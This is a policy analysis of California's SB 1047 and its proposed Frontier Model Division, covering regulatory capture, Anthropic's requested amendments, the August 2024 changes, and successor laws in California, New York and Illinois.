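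Auditors may also become too lenient, because the companies they examine choose and pay them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in that group were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

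Every version of SB 1047 let developers choose their own auditors. When the drafters dropped accreditation in July, they removed the auditors' best means of keeping out competitors, but also the state's power to disqualify auditors who were too lenient with clients. The division could still have issued guidance on conducting audits, though guidance is a weak remedy for leniency when the developer pays the auditor.

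### Guidance based on developers' own practices

The bill's use of industry practice was a more serious weakness than the fees. Until 20 June, the "covered guidance" that developers had to implement included the safety practices of "developers of comparable models". Leading companies could therefore have changed their competitors' legal duties by changing their own practices, without lobbying anyone. If three or four of them had adopted a $20 million testing programme, it might well have become an industry best practice. That sum is 2 percent of the computing cost of a $1 billion model and 20 percent of that of a $100 million one.

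The 5 June version also treated a risk as foreseeable if any other developer of a comparable model had found it. A company could therefore have lost its exemption over a weakness that a competitor had discovered but not disclosed.

The June amendments removed both provisions. Under the amended bill, the division had to consider changes in industry practice when it reviewed its guidance every two years, but developers only had to consider that guidance. Under the proposed jury instructions, jurors would still have compared a developer's protocol with those of other companies. The July version changed "comparable developers" to "similarly situated developers", which might have let a smaller company argue that a jury should not hold it to the largest laboratory's standard.

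Relying on industry practice could also have made the guidance too weak. If all the leading developers tested lightly, the division would have started from light testing as the norm. It would have depended on those companies for most of its information, since it read their protocols and had no laboratory or testing powers of its own. Even honest officials who owe nobody a favour can come to see a problem as their informants do. This seems the most likely form of capture under the bill, and neither the fee rules nor the appointment rules would have prevented it.

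### Whether the bill favoured incumbents

The complaint that SB 1047 would entrench incumbents rested on the bill's rules for derivative models. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that large companies favour models built on existing ones, while the developer of a new covered model would have to report safety incidents affecting the model and its derivatives.

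Most of the capture argument concerns the bill's definitions and duties, which would have applied with or without a division. The argument is also often wrong about which companies would have carried the burden. A startup that lightly fine-tuned Meta's Llama would have had few duties, while Meta would have kept its duties as the original developer. The bill would not have covered a startup that trained its own model for $50 million. The disadvantage would have fallen on newcomers that spent more than $100 million on a new model, because they would have faced the same rules as Google with much smaller legal departments.

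The division's decisions would have mattered to that newcomer. The bill did not specify whether the certification fee should be flat or rise with a company's size. A flat fee, as a share of computing cost, would have been ten times as high for a $100 million model as for a $1 billion one. Detailed guidance has a similar effect, since a safety team costs about the same whether the company sells one model or ten. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman saw this pattern in drug-testing rules, which large companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and in the financial reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market.

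Supporters replied that the bill's cost thresholds kept small firms out. *AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, an essay in the newsletter Accountable AI, described the $100 million threshold for new models and the $10 million threshold for modified ones as designed to exclude smaller AI companies, and judged the duties well within the major laboratories' reach. This is a good defence of the August bill but not of the division, because legislators added the $10 million threshold in the same round of amendments that removed the division. Until then, only the division's own fine-tuning threshold protected small companies that built on large models.

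### Why large developers opposed it

If the division had been a gift to large developers, they were remarkably ungrateful. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported that Meta told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", while Google warned that the state would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 startup founders also signed a letter against it. Anthropic's request to delete the division is more telling, because that company accepted other legal duties and singled out the office it might have hoped to influence. (OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, endorsed it a few days later. Both positions concerned a bill without the division.)

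Peltzman replied that industries often resist regulation, as they resisted the consumer, labour and environmental laws of the twentieth century. Once a regulator exists, however, the industry "usually plays a prominent role in what these agencies do".

A developer can sensibly oppose the bill and still try to capture the division later. Suppose a strict division would cost it $10 million a year, a lenient one $4 million, and no division nothing. The developer would oppose the bill, but if the bill passed anyway, it would pay up to $6 million a year to make the division lenient. Its opposition in 2024 would therefore not be evidence about whether it would later succeed in capturing the division.

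The calculation changes if the developer expects the division to hold back its competitors. If that protection were worth $15 million a year, even a strict division would leave the company $5 million better off, and it should have supported the bill. The opposition of Google, Meta and Anthropic is therefore decent evidence that they did not expect the division to protect them from rivals, though they could still have made it lenient. Critics who treat both industry support and industry opposition as signs of capture cannot use either to test their theory.

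### Who would have captured it

Groups other than developers could also have captured the division. In the subtitle of his essay on interest groups, the legal scholar Richard Epstein writes that industry "often comes second" (in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022). The table sets out what different groups would have wanted from the division under the July text. It leaves out teachers' unions and other professions, whose influence would have shown up as mission creep.

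| Group | What it would have wanted | Sign of success | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers wanting lighter duties | Vague guidance and a high main threshold | The threshold rises with no evidence that larger models are safe | Board and Legislature could intervene |
| Large developers wanting protection from rivals | Costly guidance based on their own protocols, and a low fine-tuning threshold | Newer companies bear most of the added cost | Developers only had to consider guidance |
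| Auditors | Longer audits and fewer qualified competitors | Audit prices rise while few new firms enter | No accreditation after 3 July |
| Advocates of strict safety rules | Low thresholds, demanding guidance and tough jury instructions | Duties tighten although evidence points to little danger | Statutory criteria and the $100 million floor for new models |

Advocates of strict safety rules fit Stigler's description of a successful interest group in some respects. They were few, cared intensely about the subject, and knew more about it than most voters. The board had no seat for them, but the division could have hired them or appointed them to the committee on AI emergencies, since no rule specified who should sit on it. However, they had far less money than the developers and could not threaten to move jobs out of California.

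Capture is also harder to define in their case. The Legislature would have created the division to prevent catastrophes, so an official who took them seriously would have been doing the job. Carrigan and Coglianese noted that Stigler's approach hardly accounts for people who enter public service because they believe in an agency's mission. A fair test would be whether the division kept tightening its rules after the evidence no longer supported them. For example, it might have kept the fine-tuning threshold low after hundreds of models above it had proved harmless. A company could have challenged that decision in court, and under the July text a division employee could have reported the division's breaches of the law to the State Auditor.

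Advocates and large developers might also have wanted the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both gain when a town bans Sunday liquor sales. Advocates might have supported a demanding test of whether a model could help build a weapon because they feared the weapon, while a large developer might have supported it because it already ran the test and its newest competitor could not afford to. No such alliance was visible in 2024, when safety groups sponsored the bill and most large developers fought it. Any later alliance would probably have formed over a technical standard that few people outside the field would have read.

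## Why the August 2024 amendments removed the division

Senator Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 on 15 August 2024, in amendments that went through the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic had asked for the removal three weeks earlier. Free-market writers had criticized the division since the spring, but the record links the change much more closely to Anthropic than to them. The amendments also gave several of the division's powers to an existing state agency, so removing the division resolved less of the dispute than it appeared to.

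### Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic made the request in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its "support if amended" letter of 23 July. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that developers should have a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. It wanted Wiener to cut or change much of the rest.

Anthropic's objection to the division followed from its objection to pre-harm enforcement. If the state could penalise a developer for an inadequate protocol, somebody had to define an adequate one, and the bill gave the division that job. Anthropic thought the science was too young for that, so it proposed that the state not judge the contents of protocols before a catastrophe. Until then, the Attorney General could act only if a developer had no protocol, ignored its own, lied about it, or created an imminent risk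 of disaster. A court can settle most of those questions by comparing a company's documents with its conduct. After a catastrophe, a court would judge the protocol by the best practice of the time, so neither stage would require standards from a state office.

That argument works for standards, but the division had other tasks that did not depend on enforcement before harm occurred, such as receiving reports of safety incidents and publishing them without names. Anthropic asked to extend the deadline for those reports from 72 hours to 15 days, but did not propose anyone else to receive them.

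Anthropic also called it reasonable for "many stakeholders" to worry that the division would have "very wide latitude" and, depending on its "opinions or political agenda", might harm startups and independent developers. Free-market critics would have recognised this concern.

Four of Anthropic's requests concerned the division or its powers:

- delete Section 11547.6, which created the division;
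- let the Government Operations Agency raise the main threshold, after public notice and comment, but not lower it;
- have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the division;
- treat a fine-tuned model as a new model only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever was greater.

Section 11547.6 also created the Board of Frontier Models and contained the power to issue guidance, so deleting it would have left California with no specialised body for frontier AI. Allowing the agency to raise the threshold but not lower it would have answered the objection that a regulator could expand its own jurisdiction. The agency could have exempted models from the bill as evidence accumulated that they were safe, but it could not have acted if smaller models turned out to be dangerous.

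Anthropic promised to support the bill if Wiener accepted every change. If he accepted only some of them, it might or might not.

### The committee hearing and the official explanation

Investors were writing to legislators at about the same time. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated 2 August, that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association addressed its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. Anthropic had also addressed its letter to Wicks.

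California's appropriations committees set costly bills aside and decide them together in one rapid hearing. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024) for 15 August shows that some bills passed, some passed with amendments, and some went no further. Senator Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate's equivalent committee, said at one hearing that her committee considers what a bill will cost the state and leaves policy to others, according to a CalMatters transcript. The changes to SB 1047 went well beyond cost. They altered the legal standard for developers, removed the threat of perjury and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

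For several days, people outside the Capitol had only summaries of the changes. Anthropic told the Los Angeles Times that it would review the new language when it became available (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). LegiScan dates the amended text to 19 August and a further version to 22 August. According to LexBlog, the later amendments appeared to affect only the board's composition.

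Calvin gave the sponsors' explanation in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that the amendments removed the division and scaled down its duties in response to people "who worried about excessive institutional overhead", and that its three most important responsibilities would go to the Government Operations Agency. Wiener's office gave a similar account, describing the change as a way to streamline the structure and pointing out that the Attorney General had always handled enforcement.

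"Overhead" could mean the cost to the state, the burden on developers, or an extra layer of government. Cost to the state is an incomplete explanation for removing the division, because developers' fees would have funded it once there were covered models to charge for. The amended bill contained no fees, so taxpayers would have paid for whatever work remained. But there was less work, and the state no longer had to finance a new office in the years before fees came in.

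### Where the powers went

The table's left column follows the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The right column follows the enrolled bill, the final text the Legislature sent to Governor Newsom.

| Power or duty | 3 July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Division revises both every year from 2027 | Government Operations Agency revises both every year from 2027 |
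| Minimum cost of a covered fine-tune | None | $10 million, adjusted for inflation |
| Safety guidance | Division issues it, developers consider it | Agency issues it every year from 2027, developers consider it |
| Auditors | Division issues advisory guidance; yearly audits start in 2028 | Agency issues binding regulations by 2027; yearly audits start in 2026 |
| Safety protocols | Developers file them with the division | Developers publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, who can demand the full text |
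| Compliance statements | To the division, under penalty of perjury | To the Attorney General, with no mention of perjury |
| Safety incidents | Developers report to the division, which publishes anonymous versions | Developers report to the Attorney General, who has no duty to publish |
| Jury instructions | Division drafts them | None; the bill lists four factors for judging reasonable care |
| Advice on emergencies and open-source AI | Division and two committees | None |
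| Fees | Division charges developers | None |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members supervise the division | Nine members approve the agency's regulations and guidance |

The amendments that removed the division also gave the state more authority over auditing. The division could only have advised auditors, but the enrolled bill required them to follow the agency's regulations and let the Attorney General seek civil penalties from any auditor who broke them intentionally or recklessly. The amendments also moved the first audits two years earlier. Because the agency had until January 2027 to issue its regulations, auditors might have worked for a year with no guidance more specific than their profession's best practices.

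The choice of which duties to keep was also odd, because the amendments dropped the publication of anonymous incident reports, which required little expertise, but kept safety guidance, which required the most of all the division's planned duties. They assigned that duty to an agency with less expertise than the division would have had.

Public disclosure made up for part of the loss. The enrolled bill would have let outsiders read developers' protocols and audit reports, except for passages removed to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information, instead of the yearly summary of developers' certifications that the division would have published under the July text.

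### Which objections the amendments answered

The amendments best addressed Ball's complaint about fine-tuned models. The bill would not have covered a firm that spent $10,000 or $1 million adapting a large model, whatever the agency did, because only the Legislature could change the $10 million threshold.

The agency could still have cut the initial fine-tuning threshold by two thirds, from 3 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP, before the $10 million floor made further cuts pointless. At the bill's ratio of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, those thresholds correspond to $30 million and $10 million of computing. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the agency could not lower the thresholds in practice, but he assumed that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million by 2027, which would require the price to fall by more than two thirds. Anthropic's formula would have protected more companies as models grew, setting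 the threshold at $100 million for someone adapting a model that had cost $1 billion to train.

(The drafters also put the $10 million figure into the definition of a derivative model. Read literally, this left cheaper fine-tunes out of both categories, so that nobody was responsible for them. Supporters assumed that the original developer was, and the bill's instruction to construe it liberally would have helped them in court.)

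The August amendments otherwise only moved the power over thresholds to another body and loosened its wording slightly, which gave almost nothing to people who thought the Legislature should set the numbers itself. The June amendments had required the revised definition to identify the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. The enrolled bill required only "significant risk", which fits more models.

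Ball's prediction of mission creep depended on an office with specialists, spare time and a budget to defend. The Government Operations Agency oversees the departments that handle the state's purchasing, personnel and computing. Frontier AI would have been a small part of its work, and it would have had less reason to seek more. But under the amended bill, developers would have sent their filings directly to the Attorney General, an elected politician who can sue them. In Ball's story about the schools, the Attorney General's own staff could have searched that paperwork for faults. They would have had less to threaten the company with, since penalties against developers required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but they could still have sought an injunction before any harm occurred.

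Removing the division probably worsened the problem of regulators' limited knowledge. The state still had to write safety guidance, and now also had to write binding rules for auditors, without the specialist staff or the fees that would have paid for them. To compensate in part, the amendments required guidance and audit rules to be consistent with what NIST and the federal AI Safety Institute had issued, and the larger board would have included experts on weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. But the board's role was to approve documents, and the bill did not provide new technical staff at the agency to draft them. Developers could have ignored poor guidance at less risk than before, because ignoring it could no longer lead to a penalty unless there was harm or an imminent threat.

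The amendments did more to address regulatory capture. They removed the fees, which ended the worry that the state would depend on a handful of companies for funding. The enrolled bill also barred board members from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, which would probably have kept a Meta employee with shares in the company out of the industry seat. A lawyer might have argued that the board did not regulate Meta, because it would have approved regulations written by somebody else. The amendments would have done little to reduce the influence of a developer with friends in the governor's office. The governor's share of appointments fell only from three in five to five in nine, and although the bill required members to be free of outside influence, whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time.

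### Anthropic's second letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August. In this second letter, also headed *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), he described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

His main remaining concern was what the Government Operations Agency could do through auditors. The agency's guidance on safety protocols did not bind developers. But developers had to undergo audits under rules the agency wrote, and the auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including its broad duty of reasonable care.

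Suppose the agency recommended a particular test for bioweapons risk and required auditors to examine how developers had handled its recommendations. A developer could lawfully skip the test, but its auditor might then list the omission in a report that went to the Attorney General and, in redacted form, to the public. Most companies would find it easier to run the test. Amodei's best understanding was that the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred, but the language was ambiguous enough to worry him. He also noted that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction under any part of the bill before anything had gone wrong.

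Amodei, whose company Anthropic now leaned towards the bill, made a milder version of the mission creep argument when he urged the state to "resist the temptation to commandeer" the bill's provisions for unrelated goals. Anthropic differed from the free-market critics mainly about timing. A libertarian who distrusts agencies on principle would not expect their problems to pass, but Amodei, who compared AI with aerospace and cars, thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew which practices worked.

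### Free-market reactions

Removing the division changed few of its critics' minds about the bill. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, called the division "eliminated in name only", on the grounds that Wiener had renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. In fact, the board had been in the bill alongside the division since June. The essay was closer to right about the substance, since the state would still have adjusted thresholds, written guidance and set rules for auditors, and a board devoted to frontier models would have approved the results. But the change was more than nominal, because the amendments also removed the division's filings, fees, jury instructions and emergency role.

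The same essay acknowledged some improvement in the bill, mostly in criminal liability, and asked why the changes had not come in April. The author suspected Wiener of holding them back to win favourable publicity late in the session.

On 27 August, eight organisations sent Newsom a joint letter asking him to veto the bill. R Street Institute published it as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), NetChoice published the same text as *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), and Chamber of Progress announced it to the press in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). R Street, NetChoice and TechFreedom favour free markets, but the other signatories included the centre-left Chamber of Progress and two regional business groups, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

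The coalition accepted that the amendments had been made in good faith, but argued that they did not fix the bill's basic flaw, which was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. It did not mention the division. It objected that the Government Operations Agency could now revise the definition of a covered model, and that the definition relied on an "average market price" for cloud computing, which would be hard or impossible to determine because large customers negotiate their own discounts. It concluded that this left developers "subject to regulatory whim".

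The pricing complaint is reasonable. If a training run costs $120 million at list prices and $80 million after discounts, the developer needs to know which figure counts. But the bill left that assessment to the developer, requiring only that it be reasonable, and the agency had no power over the price or the $100 million floor. The Attorney General could have disputed the developer's figure in court. The coalition made the bill sound worse than it was by combining a real uncertainty about prices with a separate power over compute thresholds.

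The letter also expressed regret that lawmakers had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to a feasibility study. A think tank that favors limited government would not ordinarily support a state-owned cloud service, so this passage suggests how much each signatory had compromised to produce a joint text.

Business groups outside the coalition were no more satisfied. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and duplicative. A day later, CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) promoted an analysis predicting that much of the state's AI industry would close or leave. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA, sent their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) on 30 August, after the bill had passed. If the division had been the main obstacle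 to these groups' support, removing it should have softened at least one of their responses.

### Who brought about the removal

Anthropic has by far the strongest claim to having prompted the division's removal. In a letter that reached the committee 23 days before the amendments, it asked for the division's removal by section number and proposed the agency that ended up with the power over thresholds. The amendments also included the redacted public protocols and the $10 million figure it had proposed, and dropped the clauses on perjury and uniform pricing, as it had requested. Wiener mostly confirmed the connection. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quoted him as accepting "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not all that it had asked for.

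He also credited others for the changes. *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (Campus Technology, 2024) includes a nearly identical sentence that refers to changes requested by "all stakeholders" and does not name Anthropic. In a third version, in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, he said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". On 16 August he thanked AI developers, startups and academics for their feedback in a post reproduced by Maginative. None of these statements mentions think tanks.

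Free-market critics had already objected to the bill in a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which addressed the bill roughly as it stood in early June. The Chamber of Progress named the International Center for Law & Economics and the American Consumer Institute among the letter's signatories. The signatories objected to the fees and predicted that the division would investigate companies' finances to check that nobody was secretly training a covered model, which would set regulator and developers against each other. They asked legislators to change the bill substantially or withdraw it, but did not propose deleting the division on its own. They may have been among the worried "stakeholders" whom both Anthropic and Calvin mentioned. Their criticism probably helped make the division controversial, but there is no evidence that it persuaded Wiener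 directly.

Google, Meta and OpenAI had more influence than the think tanks, but they wanted a larger change than the removal of one office. Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that all three opposed the bill because it regulated how companies develop models rather than the harms people cause with them. Pluribus News described the amendments as "designed to calm industry critics". That was probably their purpose, but Anthropic was the only large developer whose criticism noticeably softened. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were more about "optics than substance" and did little for academics or open-source developers.

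Cost probably played a small part. An appropriations committee gave Wiener a natural occasion to drop a new office, and the sponsors' talk of overhead fits that setting. But a committee concerned only with the budget would have had no reason to remove fees that developers were going to pay.

The search for votes explains the timing better. The Senate had passed the bill, including the division, almost unanimously in May. By August, opponents included Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco mayor London Breed, according to Fortune (2024). The political scientist Christian Grose told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that the bill "squeaked by" in the Assembly on 28 August. The Senate approved the amended text the next day. None of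 this reporting ties a particular legislator's vote to the division, so the evidence supports only a general need for compromise.

Wiener could also give up the division without losing much, because the Attorney General could receive the filings and another agency could write the guidance. Anthropic, a leading developer, had said it might support the bill in return for changes that included this one. Wiener faced a close vote and an undecided governor, so he had good reason to take the offer seriously.

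Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September, so the Government Operations Agency never received the powers that the division had lost.

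## What critics proposed instead and what later laws adopted

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California had no law on frontier models, and the bill's critics had to explain what they wanted instead. Their suggestions included rules on how people use AI, lawsuits after harm occurs, published safety plans, enforcement by existing agencies, private auditors, and a federal law that would stop states from regulating models. Legislators later adopted some of these. By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier developers, and New York's law created an office that resembles the proposed Frontier Model Division in several ways.

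### Punishing misuse and suing after harm

The simplest alternative critics proposed was to punish people who misuse models, mostly under existing laws against crimes such as fraud and hacking. Newsom leaned toward a similar focus on use in his veto message, objecting that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Rules on users' conduct work best where the police can find the offender and the offender fears prison. Somebody planning to release a pathogen already faces a life sentence, so a further law against doing it with AI would add almost no deterrence. If a model acts without instructions, there may be no human offender. In both cases the developer could have taken precautions beforehand, but rules on users' conduct would not require it to.

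Rules on how AI is used can also burden more companies than rules on models. Colorado's 2024 AI law put duties on businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, including many ordinary companies that SB 1047 would not have covered. Ball and Thierer criticized that law too. They wanted the state to punish conduct that had harmed somebody, and opposed requiring paperwork from every business that might cause harm.

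In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained when lawsuits control risk better than regulation does. Lawsuits work better when companies understand a risk better than officials do, and they usually cost less to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might never be sued. Frontier AI developers know more than the state, which favors lawsuits. But a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and the victims of a cyberattack might never prove which model the attacker had used. Both problems favor regulation.

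In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed to remedy the first of those problems by having courts add punitive damages in cases where a small harm could have become a disaster. Suppose a fault causes $1 million of harm and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion, more than any company could pay. The court would add $50 million, the expected cost of the disaster that did not happen. But a jury would have to estimate that probability, and experts' estimates differ by large factors.

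### Published plans, existing agencies and private verifiers

Disclosure drew support from people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. In October 2024 Ball wrote an article for Time magazine with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was far more worried about catastrophe than Ball was. They wanted leading developers to publish, among other things, their safety arguments and the goals they train models to follow. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers.

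A disclosure law does not require officials to know which precautions work, and it lets outsiders compare companies and criticize the laggards. But each company words its own safety plan, and a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. If the state penalizes broken promises, developers take more legal risk by writing precise plans, such as a commitment to run a named test by a certain date.

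Cowen preferred to rely on existing regulators. Health and banking regulators know their own industries, but California had no agency whose ordinary work covered engineered pathogens and runaway software. The Legislature would have had to give the job to an agency with other duties, as it did in August 2024 with the Government Operations Agency.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, Ball proposed that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers who chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models, which would limit the liability that some free-market writers wanted to rely on. Several certifiers could try different tests, which would avoid the risk of a single compulsory method missing something.

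Somebody would still have to authorize the certifiers. Developers who could choose among them would have a reason to pick the most lenient, since any valid certificate would bring the same legal protection. The official in charge could withdraw authorization from a lenient certifier, but would first have to know what adequate testing looks like, and critics had doubted that the division could know this.

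### The Ball-Rozenshtein proposal

In June 2024 Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare that Congress should override (preempt) state laws on the safety of AI models. They reasoned that developers train one model and offer it everywhere, so a California rule on how to build it would affect people in other states who have no vote in California. They also considered the dangers SB 1047 addressed, such as weapons and attacks on infrastructure, to be national concerns. Under their proposal, states could still regulate how people used AI.

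The argument is strongest against a state rule that stops a release or changes how a company trains a model, because the rule would also affect what customers in other states, such as Ohio, can use. It is weaker against a requirement to publish information, which does not change the product.

Preemption also poses a problem for critics who distrust agencies, because a federal frontier office could have every fault they expected in the division, and developers could not avoid it by moving to another state. If Congress displaced state laws without writing its own, developers would not face such an office, but they would also have no duty to publish a safety plan. To address this, Ball drafted a proposal in 2025 that combined preemption with federal transparency duties for the largest developers.

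### Who now does the division's four jobs

The division would mainly have received reports, written safety guidance, set the compute thresholds and, in versions of the bill before July 2024, approved auditors. Later laws divided these tasks among several bodies and dropped one almost entirely.

| Task | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) |
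|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; Attorney General also gets incident reports | Government Operations Agency gets verifiers' annual reports and complaints about auditors |
| Writing safety guidance | Nobody; developers write their own frameworks | Developers write their own frameworks; the department can add reporting rules | Developers write their own frameworks | Agency writes criteria for verifiers, not for developers |
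| Setting thresholds | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislature, with recommendations from the office | Legislature | No compute threshold |
| Approving auditors | No audit required | No audit required | Developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Agency designates verifiers and registers auditors |

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including weight security and third-party testing. They must also publish summaries of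 their risk assessments when they release a model.

The revenue test addresses the complaint about incumbents better than SB 1047 did. A newcomer that trains a very large model has to publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. However, revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Safe Superintelligence, founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, so it would be exempt from the heavier duties whatever it built.

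SB 53 also avoids the problem Ball raised with fine-tuned models. On the natural reading, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, so the act does not cover a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, the period Anthropic requested in 2024. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office reviews the reports and keeps them out of public records. From January 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary every year, which restores a duty that the August 2024 amendments dropped. It can pass reports to other parts of the government, but the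 act gives it no power to tell a developer how to test a model.

SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers theft only when it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model, the developer could therefore wait to report it until somebody got hurt, even though the report would be most useful as an early warning.

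Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only for four kinds of failure: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the company's own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the July 2024 text of SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation. A state official could do little with SB 53 to pressure a company over an unrelated matter such as AI tutors, but a large developer might treat $1 million as a cost of doing business.

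SB 53 still allows some enforcement before harm occurs, but it does not require the state to decide which precautions are good enough. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and an honest description of a weak approach would apparently satisfy the act.

The Department of Technology, where SB 1047 had first placed the division, now advises on thresholds. By January 2027 and every year afterwards, it must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could check the answer. Critics of SB 1047 had raised the first two concerns. The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature and cannot change the thresholds itself.

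The definition of catastrophic risk is also limited to a fixed list: weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, and escape from human control. In each case, a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The definition omits SB 1047's clause on harms "of comparable severity," which one critic had imagined the state using to treat a fake image as a catastrophe.

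### New York's new office

New York's law came closer to the division's design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

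The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions and duties. It also creates an office solely to carry out the act, within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Developers must report incidents to the office within 72 hours and normally send it quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office must agree to any other schedule for the summaries, whereas California lets a large developer set its own.

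Large developers pay for the office. The department charges them "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, without the word "reasonable" that limited the fees in SB 1047. If the office cost $5 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for a large developer. The act does not specify the basis for the shares, so they might be equal or rise with a company's size. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted that neither the earlier versions nor California's law included the charge.

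A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share. This requirement is closer to registering a business than to getting permission for a model, though its wording would alarm opponents of licensing. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the act sets no safety test for filing it. Still, the office prescribes the form and can require further information in it, and after a hearing it can act against a company that files late or falsely.

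The office has the power to make rules. According to MultiState, the department can adopt regulations to carry out the act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". That wording does not let it write safety standards outright, but a rule requiring developers to publish the results of a particular bioweapons test would in practice require them to run the test, since otherwise they would have nothing to publish. A court might strike down such a rule, but as SB 1047 stood after 20 June 2024, its division could only have recommended the test.

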